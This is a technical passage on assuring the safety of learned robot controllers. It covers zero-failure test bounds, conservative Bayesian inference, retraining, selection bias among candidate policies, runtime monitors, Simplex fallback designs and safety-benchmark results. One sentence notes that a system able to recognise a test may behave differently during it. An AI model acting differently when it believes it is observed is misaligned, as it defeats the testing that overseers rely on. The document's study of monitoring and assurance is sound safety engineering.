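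The lowest failure probability that testing can show depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 2011 to readers who had taken a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, from their work. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a threshold of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. Showing that a robot meets it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which a group of robots could complete in days. Designers can also relax the requirement on the policy by adding separate protection. If an independent gate keeps people out of the crossing, the robot's policy can fail more often without endangering anyone.

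### The Bayesian reply

A 95% confidence bound means that a policy whose failure probability p is above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the policy has a 95% probability of being safe enough. To calculate the probability that the policy is safe enough, engineers need Bayes' theorem and a prior, which is how probable they considered each value of p before the test.

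The main Bayesian reply to the classical limits is that a favourable prior can replace some testing. Engineers seldom start from complete ignorance, since they may know how similar systems performed or have verified part of the design. But a strong conclusion from a short test needs a prior that is nearly as strong. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 practically has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

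A full prior also contains more detail than engineers can usually justify. They may have good reasons to be 90% confident that p is below some value, but they rarely have reasons for a particular curve. If the test runs produce few or no violations, the shape of that curve can determine the result.

With conservative Bayesian inference, engineers do not have to choose a prior curve. They state only the few probabilities they can defend, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those probabilities gives after the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for driverless cars that can also account for failures during the test.

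For the robot, suppose the engineers are 90% confident before the test that the violation probability is at most 10⁻⁸. They want to be 95% confident that it is at most 10⁻⁶. The worst prior for a clean test turns out to be very simple. It puts 90% of the probability exactly at 10⁻⁸ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁶. The second point is the worst place because a policy barely over the limit is the hardest bad policy to expose. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal of 10⁻⁸ and p the required bound of 10⁻⁶, the confidence after n clean runs is

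θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If a violation occurs, the engineers also need a floor, the lowest violation probability they consider possible. The table uses a floor of 10⁻¹².

| Method | Runs needed with no violation | Runs needed with one violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical bound | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 0.75 million | 14.6 million |
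| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 5.2 million | 19.0 million |

With strong prior confidence, a clean test can be a quarter as long as the classical one. Zhao and colleagues found the same saving in their calculation for cars. After one violation, however, the test must be about three times as long as the classical one. The worst prior then puts the 90% at the floor, where a violation is almost impossible, so observing one is strong evidence that the policy is not in the good group. No number of clean runs can support a bound below 10⁻⁸ on this basis, because the engineers have stated no belief about lower values.

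The number of clean trials required can depend heavily on the shape of the prior, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, software needs 4,602 clean trials before its chance of completing the next 46 without failure reaches about 99%. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p and assumed the worst within each range, the requirement rose to 46,861. Assuming the prior's exact shape had therefore shortened the test by about 90%.

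The main difficulty is justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest two sources: the record of similar systems and simple safety components that engineers can verify by conventional means. A shield with a well-tested model could be such a component. A good record is harder to turn into a high prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But the developers would need to know that all eight earlier policies met the goal of 10⁻⁸, and showing this by testing alone would take about 300 million clean runs for each policy. The next policy must also be similar to the earlier ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between software projects, let alone between learned policies.

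Expert analysis doesn't remove the problem either. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses have often supported very low accident probabilities that turned out to be wrong. A prior based on such an analysis should allow for this record of errors. Conservative Bayesian inference protects against wrong assumptions about details the engineers left open, but it doesn't protect against an error in the 90% figure itself.

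### What the calculation takes for granted

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the engineers make their 10,000 runs over 100 days, with 100 runs a day, and the camera fails only when low sunlight enters through a window. Runs on the same day then succeed or fail together, so the test has only 100 independent samples, and a test with no failures shows only that at most about 3% of days cause failures. The same problem arises if the engineers run 200 simulated warehouse layouts 50 times each.

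If assessors doubt that test outcomes are independent, a long run of tests without failures can eventually lower their confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, used a model in which one failure can make the next more or less likely. In their first example, the assessors are 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, want to show that it is at most 10⁻⁴, and have some suspicion that the outcomes cluster. Their conservative confidence rises at first, but after enough clean tests it falls, as it becomes more plausible that the tests are too easy or that the equipment is missing failures.

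If the system might be perfect, the confidence doesn't fall, but it has a limit. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 10% suspicion of clustering, the limit is about 87.5%, however long the test. To reach 95%, the assessors would have to reduce the suspicion below about 3.7%, which they could do by checking the tests. A few isolated failures can also help in some cases, because they are evidence against perfect clustering. The confidence can then eventually approach 100%, although this takes much more testing.

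The bound applies only to situations distributed as they were in the test. As He and colleagues point out, a simulation only estimates how the real system and its environment behave, so it may understate the risk.

Suppose the robot breaks the rule in 1% of runs when the crossing is crowded and never at other times. In the test, the crossing is crowded in 1% of runs, so the violation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the robot has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a violation. In the real warehouse, the crossing is crowded in 20% of runs, so the violation probability is 20 in 10,000, nearly seven times the bound of 3 in 10,000. More runs under the same test conditions would lower the bound but would not correct for the difference in crowding.

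The conditions can also change after the test, for example when the warehouse adds a night shift or people learn that the robot always brakes for them. Test runs also differ from real use if the system can recognise a test and behaves differently in it.

The result depends on a **correct violation detector**, the person or program that decides whether each run broke the rule. If the detector misses half of all violations, 10,000 runs with no detected violations support an upper bound on the violation rate of 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If it misses every violation of a certain kind, the test gives no information about that kind. For example, a simulator that checks positions once a second can miss a person who enters the crossing and jumps back within half a second.

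Engineers can test the detector by staging violations. If it catches all 59 staged violations, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such violations. This result may not apply to real violations, which may be harder to detect than staged ones.

### Retraining and repair

The bound also assumes that the policy stays the same. This is a serious restriction for a learned system, because developers often retrain it when they have new data or have seen a failure. Retraining adjusts weights that the policy uses in every situation, so a correction for one situation may change the behaviour in others. The new policy has its own violation probability, and strictly speaking, runs of the old policy do not count towards a bound on it.

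Zhao and colleagues calculate how the number of new test runs required depends on the developers' confidence that the new policy is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old policy has completed the 755,000 clean runs that it needed under the 90% prior. If the developers are certain that the new policy is no worse, the old runs count in full and the developers need no new ones. If they are 99% confident, they need about 206,000 new clean runs. If they are 80% confident, they need about 1.9 million, more than twice as many as the old policy needed.

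The last result arises because the 90% prior concerned only the old policy, even though the developers seem to know more now than they did at the start. For the new policy, they have only the 80% belief that it is no worse, and in the other 20% of cases the old record gives no assurance. If they have direct reasons to be confident in the new policy, such as an unchanged shield, they can use those reasons and treat the new test as a fresh start.

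Developers may retrain a system to correct a violation that occurs during the test. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is then more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the record and start again. With the uniform prior in their example, a fresh start would take 4,602 clean trials, while counting the failure raises the total to 9,229. Keeping the failure is cautious only if the repair did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount, and the only remedy they see is a long period of use without a failure caused by the repair.

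Developers can also gain only limited reliability by finding and correcting failures one at a time. Common faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and correcting them improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program to the reliability that aviation requires. They estimated that developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

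When developers retrain a policy on failed test runs, the situations in those runs become part of its training data. If the policy then handles them, it may have learned only those cases. The developers need to test it in new situations from the same operating conditions to find out whether it has learned anything more general.

### Choosing among many policies

Training usually produces many candidate policies, because developers start from different random seeds, change the settings and save copies of the policy as it trains. They may then test all the candidates and keep one that passes.

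Suppose developers have 100 policies, each of which breaks the rule in 1% of runs, and test each one 300 times. The chance that a given policy completes all 300 runs without a violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. On average, about five of the 100 therefore pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. For 300 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability is 0.99%. The developers can therefore present any policy that passed with a correct calculation that puts its violation probability below 1%, although it breaks the rule as often as the policies that failed.

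The problem is smaller but remains if some of the candidates are good. If 10 of the 100 never break the rule and the other 90 break it in 1% of runs, about 14 policies pass, and four or five of them are bad. Nearly a third of the policies that pass a test at 95% confidence are then unsafe by the developers' own standard. This share can be far above 5% because the test's 5% error rate is a fraction of the bad policies that enter it, not of all the policies that pass.

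Retesting a single policy has the same effect. If developers run the 300-run test up to 20 times and report the first result without violations, a policy with a 1% violation probability per run has about a 63% chance of passing.

The simplest correction is to choose a policy first and then test it with new runs. If the five survivors each face another 300 runs, the chance that any of them passes again is about 22%. Alternatively, the developers can divide the permitted 5% error among all the candidates. With 100 candidates, each gets 0.05% and needs 757 clean runs instead of 299. For a bound of one in a million, the number rises from 3 million to 7.6 million. Either correction requires far fewer additional runs than lowering the bound tenfold. But the second requires a count of every policy the developers tried, including those they abandoned after an early violation. An outside assessor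 who sees only the winner's clean record can't reconstruct that count.

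## What a runtime monitor can and cannot decide

Testing gives an upper limit on how often a policy breaks a rule, but it can't prevent a violation in use. A runtime monitor checks each run as it happens, and together with a fallback controller it can keep some of the policy's errors from becoming violations. Whether this lets developers test less depends mostly on how they know that the monitor works.

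### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A monitor for a temporal logic rule is usually an automaton, a machine with a finite number of modes. It reads the states of the run one by one, and after each state it either changes mode or stays in the same one. Each mode has a verdict. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define the verdict as "violated" if no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "undecided" otherwise.

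The rule "¬(robot in crossing) U (gate closed)" requires the robot to stay out of the crossing until the gate closes. Its monitor has three modes:

| Present mode | Reading | Next mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undecided | Gate open, robot outside the crossing | Undecided |
| Undecided | Gate open, robot in the crossing | Violated |
| Undecided | Gate closed | Satisfied |
| Violated or satisfied | Anything | No change |

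Software can build such a monitor from the formula. It first constructs two automata, one that accepts the infinite runs that satisfy the rule and one that accepts those that break it. In each, it removes the modes from which no acceptable continuation remains. The monitor then follows both automata as it reads the run. If the first has no mode left to move to, no continuation can satisfy the rule and the verdict is "violated". If the second has none left, the verdict is "satisfied". In the worst case, the number of modes grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for the common rules that Bauer and colleagues tried, it was about equal to that length.

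The monitor for the warehouse rule "always not (robot and person in crossing)" has only two modes, "undecided" and "violated", so it can never confirm the rule on an unfinished run. The monitor for "eventually delivered" has the modes "undecided" and "satisfied". It can never report a violation on an unfinished run, because the goods may still arrive after any delay.

A monitor can never decide some rules either way, such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again, forever". Whatever the robot has done so far, it could still keep returning forever or never return again. The monitor for this rule always outputs "undecided", so it is useless. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 rules from a collection of common specification patterns, and 43 or 44 of them (the paper gives both figures) were of this kind.

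Developers can often fix such a rule by adding a deadline. A monitor cannot decide "every request eventually gets an answer," but it can decide "every request gets an answer within 30 seconds" because a missed deadline is a violation. Similarly, if an "always" rule covers only the first 600 steps of a run, the monitor can report "satisfied" after step 600, though only for that run.

A long period without a verdict is not always evidence that the system is obeying the rule. Every violation of a safety formula shows up after a finite time, but violations of other formulas may not. For example, suppose a rule allows a robot either to stay in its lane forever or to use both the lane and the shoulder until it reaches its dock. The monitor returns "undecided" at every step whether the robot stays in the lane forever, which obeys the rule, or drives on the shoulder forever, which breaks it.

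These verdicts also assume that the monitor receives every fact the rule mentions. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a monitor relative to an observer who receives only some of the information. Such a monitor can reach a verdict only when the observations are enough to determine whether the rule is satisfied or violated. If a shelf hides half the crossing from the camera, the readings may be the same whether or not a person is standing in the hidden half. A monitor that reads only this camera must then return "undecided", even if the robot and a person are in the crossing together.

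### A margin instead of a verdict

The monitor's verdict is the same whether the robot and a person miss each other by five metres or five centimetres. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities that change over time, adds a number that distinguishes the two cases. Its formulas compare measurements with thresholds, and its operators can have time windows, as in "always during the next ten seconds".

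The number, called the margin or robustness, follows from a few rules. The margin of "distance > 2 m" at a given moment is the distance minus 2 m. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive result means the measurements satisfy the formula, and a negative one means they violate it.

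For the crossing rule, let r be the robot's distance from the crossing and p the distance of the nearest person, with negative values for positions inside. The rule requires that at every moment r > 0 or p > 0, so the margin is

min over time of max(r, p)

Suppose r is 6, 4, 2 and 0.5 m at four successive moments, while p is 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 m. The larger values at each moment are 6, 4, 2 and 1.2 m, and the margin is the smallest of these, 1.2 m. If every measurement was accurate to within 1.2 m, the robot did not break the rule at any of these moments. As the run continues, the margin can fall but never rise.

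A margin can also guide learning. Fulton and Platzer converted their monitor's yes-or-no conditions into a number that measures how far the system is from a situation its model describes. When they used this number as a reward, the system entered fewer unsafe states in their experiments.

But the margin covers only what the formula measures. The crossing rule doesn't include speed, and 1.2 m, which is plenty for a stationary robot, is too little for one moving quickly.

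### Raising the alarm in time

A robot travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², that is 2 m. If half a second passes between the sensor reading and the moment the brakes engage, the robot covers another metre, for a total of 3 m. If the monitor raises the alarm only when the robot reaches the edge of the crossing, the robot therefore stops 3 m past that edge.

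Much research on runtime enforcement concerns conventional software, where an enforcer can wait to step in until the next event would break the rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that this may be too late for a learned system. An enforcer for a physical system must look far enough ahead to prevent the violation, and engineers may not know how far that is. It must also decide immediately, because the environment keeps changing while it computes.

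In some simulations, a monitor can prevent violations just by blocking the next action. In *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues trained programs in 150 randomly generated grid worlds and checked each proposed action against a set of rules before the program carried it out. The monitors blocked every violation. However, a program in a grid world moves one cell at a time and has no momentum, so blocking a step leaves it where it was.

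The warehouse monitor needs a prediction, and it must raise the alarm while a safe action is still available. Suppose the crossing is 4 m long and the robot 1 m long. The robot's last chance to stop is 3 m before the crossing. If it drives on from there, it must travel 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 m to clear the crossing, which takes four seconds. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 6 m in that time, and someone running at 3 m/s covers 12 m. The robot may therefore continue only if no one is within 12 m of the crossing, or within 6 m if the engineers assume that nobody runs.

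Once the robot is past that point, braking may be the worst response because the robot would stop in the crossing. The fallback controller then has to move the robot out of the crossing. If the monitor let the robot continue while someone was too close, both actions may fail to prevent the violation.

### Simplex and its assumptions

The Simplex architecture is the standard way to combine a monitor with a fallback controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), researchers first proposed it as a safe way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system is running. It consists of a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a learned system, the policy is the high-performance controller.

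The safe controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up.

The monitor leaves the policy in control only if the fallback controller could still keep the rule at the next check, whatever the policy does until then. If this holds at the start and the monitor applies the test at every check, the system never reaches a state from which the fallback controller can't keep the rule. If the robot's checks are 0.2 seconds apart, it can travel 0.4 m between them at its top speed of 2 m/s, so the monitor has to start braking 3.4 m before the crossing instead of 3 m, unless the crossing will stay clear.

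As with a shield, this argument holds however bad the policy is. But it holds only if the monitor and fallback controller are correct, the readings are accurate, and the assumed limits on how the robot and people move are valid. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration, its braking distance doubles from 2 m to 4 m, and the monitor triggers too late even if its code is correct.

Engineers disagree about how much of this they must prove in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one approach that requires engineers to verify the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback controller, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Before the policy's next command takes effect, the fallback controller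 proposes a sequence of commands to follow it, and the monitor checks whether the whole plan is safe. If it is, the monitor stores the plan as a backup; otherwise, the system carries out the last plan that passed. The fallback controller can therefore be a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes. In one case study, such networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, although some of their commands were unsafe. The check still relies on a model that predicts the effects of the commands.

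In the traditional design, the fallback controller stays in control forever after a switch, so a warehouse would lose the benefit of its policy after the first alarm. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to return control to the policy and to retrain it while the system runs. The monitor and the fallback controller remain in place during retraining, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the new policy is better.

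### Deriving the monitor from a proof

It is easy to choose the wrong condition for a monitor to check. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, avoid this by deriving the condition from a safety proof. Fulton and Platzer use the same method for the runtime check around their learning program.

Their main example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller sets the flow f to between −1 and 1 litres per second, and at most ε seconds pass before it can change the flow again. If the tank holds x litres and its capacity is m, a theorem prover can show that the tank is safe as long as

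f ≤ (m − x)/ε

If a tank holds 100 litres, contains 99 litres and is checked every two seconds, the inflow limit is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chose 1 litre per second, a monitor that checked only whether the level was below 100 litres would raise no alarm, and the tank would overflow before the next check.

ModelPlex derives the monitor from the statement "some run of the verified model leads from the previous readings to the present ones". This statement involves differential equations and is hard to check quickly, so the theorem prover converts it in advance into an ordinary arithmetic condition and proves that the condition implies the statement. At runtime, the monitor only has to insert the readings into the condition. If the condition holds, the observed step fits the verified model. The conversion may make the condition stricter than necessary, which causes false alarms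 but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

ModelPlex produces three monitors. The controller monitor checks a command before it takes effect, and would reject a flow of 1 litre per second at a level of 99. The model monitor compares what happened with the equations. After two seconds at 0.5 litres per second from the same level, the tank should be at 100, so a reading of 100.2 means extra water is coming in, but by then the tank has already overflowed. The prediction monitor allows for such deviations in advance. If up to 0.1 litres per second might leak in, it permits a flow of at most 0.4.

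These guarantees require a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model, a maximum time between checks, and a fail-safe action that the engineers have proved safe. Mitsch and Platzer write that no safety guarantee is possible if the deviation can be arbitrarily large. For a water pipe, the limit comes from the pipe's diameter. For the warehouse, the engineers would have to use observation to set a limit on how suddenly a person can change direction.

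### Why the monitor needs as much testing as the policy

Suppose the policy makes an error in 1 run in 1,000, meaning that it would break the rule if nothing intervened. The monitor's miss rate, the share of these errors for which it gives no timely alarm, is 1 in 100. If the fallback controller always succeeds after a timely alarm, the robot breaks the rule in

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

of its runs. This is a hundredfold improvement, and the engineers may hope to confirm it with two short tests, one of the policy and one of the monitor.

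But testing the monitor takes many runs. To be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most 1 in 100, the engineers need to see it catch about 300 errors without a miss. The policy makes an error only once in 1,000 runs, so they need about 300,000 runs to see 300 errors. If they instead tested the robot directly with the monitor switched on, they would also need about 300,000 clean runs to show, by the zero-failure bound, that the violation probability is at most 1 in 100,000.

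The two numbers match for any error probability p and miss rate q. The monitor test needs about 3/q errors, which take about 3/(pq) runs to collect. The direct test has to confirm a violation probability of pq, which also takes about 3/(pq) runs. A better policy makes the monitor harder to test because it makes fewer errors.

The engineers need fewer test runs if they can provoke errors. In a simulator, they might start 300 runs from situations in which the policy is about to drive into an occupied crossing. They also need about 3,000 error-free runs to show that the policy's error probability is at most 1 in 1,000. If errors occur, they need somewhat more runs. The total is around 3,300 runs instead of 300,000.

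This works only if the provoked errors are representative of the errors the policy makes in use. Suppose 95% of its real errors involve a person walking into the crossing, and the other 5% a person kneeling behind a trolley. If the engineers stage only the first kind, the monitor may catch all 300 and still miss every error of the second kind. Its true miss rate would then be 5%, five times the limit the test seemed to confirm.

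The monitor's miss rate must also apply to the situations in which the policy errs. An average over all dangerous situations isn't enough, because the same situation may be hard for both the policy and the monitor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes this as variation in difficulty. If one component has failed, the situation is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. The probability that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus the covariance between the difficulty for one component and the difficulty for the other, and engineers seldom know this covariance.

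Multiplying the policy's average error probability by the monitor's average miss probability can greatly underestimate the probability of a violation when both are higher under the same conditions. Suppose the light is poor in 1% of runs. The policy errs in 5% of these runs and in about 0.05% of the others, so its overall error probability is about 1 in 1,000. The monitor would miss 50% of errors in poor light and about 0.5% otherwise, an average of about 1 in 100 over all runs. Multiplying the two averages gives 1 violation in 100,000 runs. But the runs in poor light alone contribute 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000, so the true violation probability is about 25 times the product of the averages.

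### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Assessors estimate the probability that the monitor has any fault that could ever make it miss an error, rather than how often it misses one. A monitor without such faults is "perfect". Assessors can't be certain that a monitor is perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby call it "possibly perfect".

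For a violation to occur, the policy must err and the monitor must miss the error. A perfect monitor never misses, so the monitor must also be imperfect. Whether the monitor is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't change from run to run. Learning that it has a fault somewhere therefore says nothing about whether the policy will err in the next run. For known values of the two probabilities, this gives

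P(violation) ≤ P(policy errs) × P(monitor is imperfect)

The bound is cautious because it treats an imperfect monitor as if it missed every error.

With an error probability of 1 in 1,000 and 99% confidence that the monitor is perfect, the bound is again 1 in 100,000. This confidence can come from a very simple design, a precise specification and a machine-checked proof, so the engineers don't have to wait for 300 errors. Testing adds some support if the monitor misses nothing, but a single miss shows that it isn't perfect.

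The figure of 1 in 100,000 per run also means something different for a possibly perfect monitor. With a measured miss rate of 1%, a warehouse with 1,000 runs a day would have a violation about every 100 days. With a possibly perfect monitor, there is a 99% probability that the warehouse will never have a violation and a 1% probability that it could have one every day. The figure averages these two possibilities, so it expresses the assessors' uncertainty and need not match the violation rate of any warehouse.

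The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The assessors required only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A second, hard-wired system was so much simpler that one could conceivably claim it was perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for such components, but they conceded in 2012 that no one had experience in assessing these probabilities.

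Assessors are uncertain about both numbers, and their doubts may be connected. If the policy fails in testing, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also affect the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby describe a cautious method, taken from work by Littlewood and Povyakalo, that multiplies the two bounds and adds the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that the policy errs at most once in 10,000 runs, and 90% confident that the monitor's probability of imperfection is at most 1 in 10,000, they can be 85% confident in a bound of 1 in 100 million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the requirement of perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

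For a robot with a learned controller, the argument may cover only part of the monitor. The program that compares a distance with a braking formula is short enough that engineers could prove it correct. But the program that finds people in a camera image is probably another neural network, and no one could plausibly claim that it never misses anyone. Littlewood and Rushby make a similar distinction, writing that the match between a monitored property and the real event varies from case to case, so assessors have to measure its reliability rather than classify it as simply perfect or imperfect.

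### Shared sensors and the wrong rule

Even a perfect monitor can't correct a false reading. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term for failures that the main system and the monitor share. For the robot, the bound becomes

M + P(policy errs) × P(monitor is imperfect)

where M is the probability of a violation caused by a shared component and the policy's errors no longer include these cases. Suppose 1 in 5 of the policy's errors occurs because the camera fails to detect a person, and the monitor uses the same camera. M is then 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the target of 1 in 100,000. No improvement to the monitor's program would reduce it. The engineers could install a separate sensor, such as a light beam across the crossing, but dust or a power failure could still disable both.

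An alarm can also fail because of how engineers connect it to the rest of the system. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, and argue that the monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

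Safety-critical software usually does what its specification requires, and when something goes wrong, the mistake is often in the specification. This is a reason to take the monitored rule from the safety requirements of the whole system. For example, a monitor that only checks whether a robot carries out its policy's braking commands would miss every case in which the policy fails to brake.

### The burden of false alarms

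In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled, and it rolled faster than 40 degrees per second as its pilots struggled to recover. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above that threshold as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays. The monitor worked as specified, as Littlewood and Rushby note, but the assumption that an implausible reading indicates a fault was wrong in the kind of emergency in which the pilots most needed their instruments.

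Most false alarms do less harm, but there can be many of them. The false alarm rate is the share of safe runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose this rate is 1%, the warehouse has 1,000 runs a day, and the policy errs in about one of them. The monitor almost always catches the error, but it also raises about ten false alarms a day, so only about 1 alarm in 11 is real. If the developers improve the policy until it errs once in 100,000 runs, the monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Workers who have to restart the robot after every alarm may start to ignore the alarms or switch off the monitor.

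Keeping false alarms to 1% of safe runs is hard when a monitor checks often. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 6,000 checks in a ten-minute run. If each check independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, about 0.6% of safe runs will contain at least one.

False alarm rates are easier to measure than miss rates because nearly every run is safe. In 10,000 ordinary runs, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms, enough for a fairly good estimate. The same runs contain only about ten errors from which to estimate the miss rate. Developers who adjust a monitor on ordinary runs therefore learn much more about its false alarms than about its misses, and they may be tempted to make it less sensitive.

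Littlewood and Rushby compare the two kinds of failure by multiplying the rate of each by the harm it causes. Suppose a wider braking zone would reduce violations from 1 in 100,000 runs to 1 in 200,000 and raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. In every 200,000 runs, the wider zone would prevent one violation and cause about 4,000 extra false alarms. It is worthwhile if a violation is more than 4,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, which is likely if the violation could injure someone and the stop delays the robot by half a minute. The balance changes if the stop is itself dangerous, for example because a forklift is following close behind the robot.

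## Experiments that run trained policies many times

Researchers often compare safer training methods on the simulated tasks of Safety Gymnasium, which OpenAI introduced in 2019 and other researchers have since extended. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot must reach a goal, push a box or drive in circles without touching hazards or leaving a permitted area. In its velocity tasks, a hopping or swimming robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. The simulator adds a cost whenever the robot breaks one of these rules, so a run with zero cost has no violations.

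### Violation rates in a training benchmark

Wagner and colleagues used seven of these tasks to test SB-TRPO, a training method they released in December 2025 and later revised. The method improves the policy in small updates. Each update must achieve a set fraction (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction possible for an update of that size, and within that requirement it is chosen to raise the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the method in a finite environment, the average cost approaches the lowest achievable value, which is zero if some policy can avoid all violations.

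One study compared SB-TRPO with ten existing methods and set the cost limit of all ten to zero. Each method trained on each task for 20 million steps with each of five random seeds. The study's main safety measure is the safety probability, the share of runs without a violation.

On Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, SB-TRPO had a safety probability of 1.0. On Point Goal and Car Goal, where two types of robot have to reach a goal among hazards, its safety probabilities were 0.68 and 0.66, so about a third of the runs broke the rule. The table gives the results of six methods on Point Goal. The reward column counts every run with a violation as zero.

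| Method | Safety probability | Average reward | Average cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-TRPO | 0.88 | −2.2 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 0.86 | −1.3 | 9.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79 | 0.09 | 17 |
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 | 18 |
| FOCOPS | 0.34 | 2.2 | 88 |
| CUP | 0.15 | 0.95 | 110 |

The two safest methods earned negative rewards, which a robot gets in this task by moving away from the goal. In videos of the similar Car Goal task, policies from both methods tended to stay out of the area around the goal and hazards. They resemble the warehouse robot that obeys its rule by never using the crossing, but they still broke the rule in more than a tenth of their runs.

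Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse feedback. In the Goal tasks, the robot incurs a cost only when it touches something, so it learns nothing from near misses. Estimates from a limited number of runs also add noise to every update. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards during deployment.

The same results show that average cost is a poor measure of compliance with a hard rule. SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18 per run, below the usual limit of 25, so a developer who applied that limit would accept a policy that breaks the rule in a third of its runs. Average cost can also rank two methods in the wrong order. On Swimmer Velocity, 12% of runs with a method called P3O contained a violation, compared with 2% of SB-TRPO's, yet P3O had the lower average cost, at 0.22 against 0.87.

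Wagner and colleagues also trained four of the existing methods with a cost limit of 15 instead of zero. On Swimmer Velocity, where the higher limit allows some speeding, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.001, so nearly every run included speeding.

### What a score of 1.0 means

Wagner and colleagues averaged rewards and costs over the last 50 runs for each seed. If the safety probability comes from the same 50 runs, a score of 1.0 means that each policy completed all 50 without a violation. By the zero-failure bound, such a policy could still break the rule in up to about 6% of its runs. In a warehouse with 500 runs a day, that would be up to about 30 runs with a violation each day.

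Pooling the five seeds gives 250 runs and a bound of about 1.2%, but this bound applies to the average of five different policies. A developer would install only one of them, which was run only 50 times. To show that its violation probability is below one in a million, the developer would need 60,000 times as many runs.

A perfect score can also result from rounding. SB-TRPO's average cost on Hopper Velocity was 0.00028 rather than zero, so at least one run must have contained a violation. The difference hardly matters when comparing training methods, but it does matter under a hard rule, which allows no violations.

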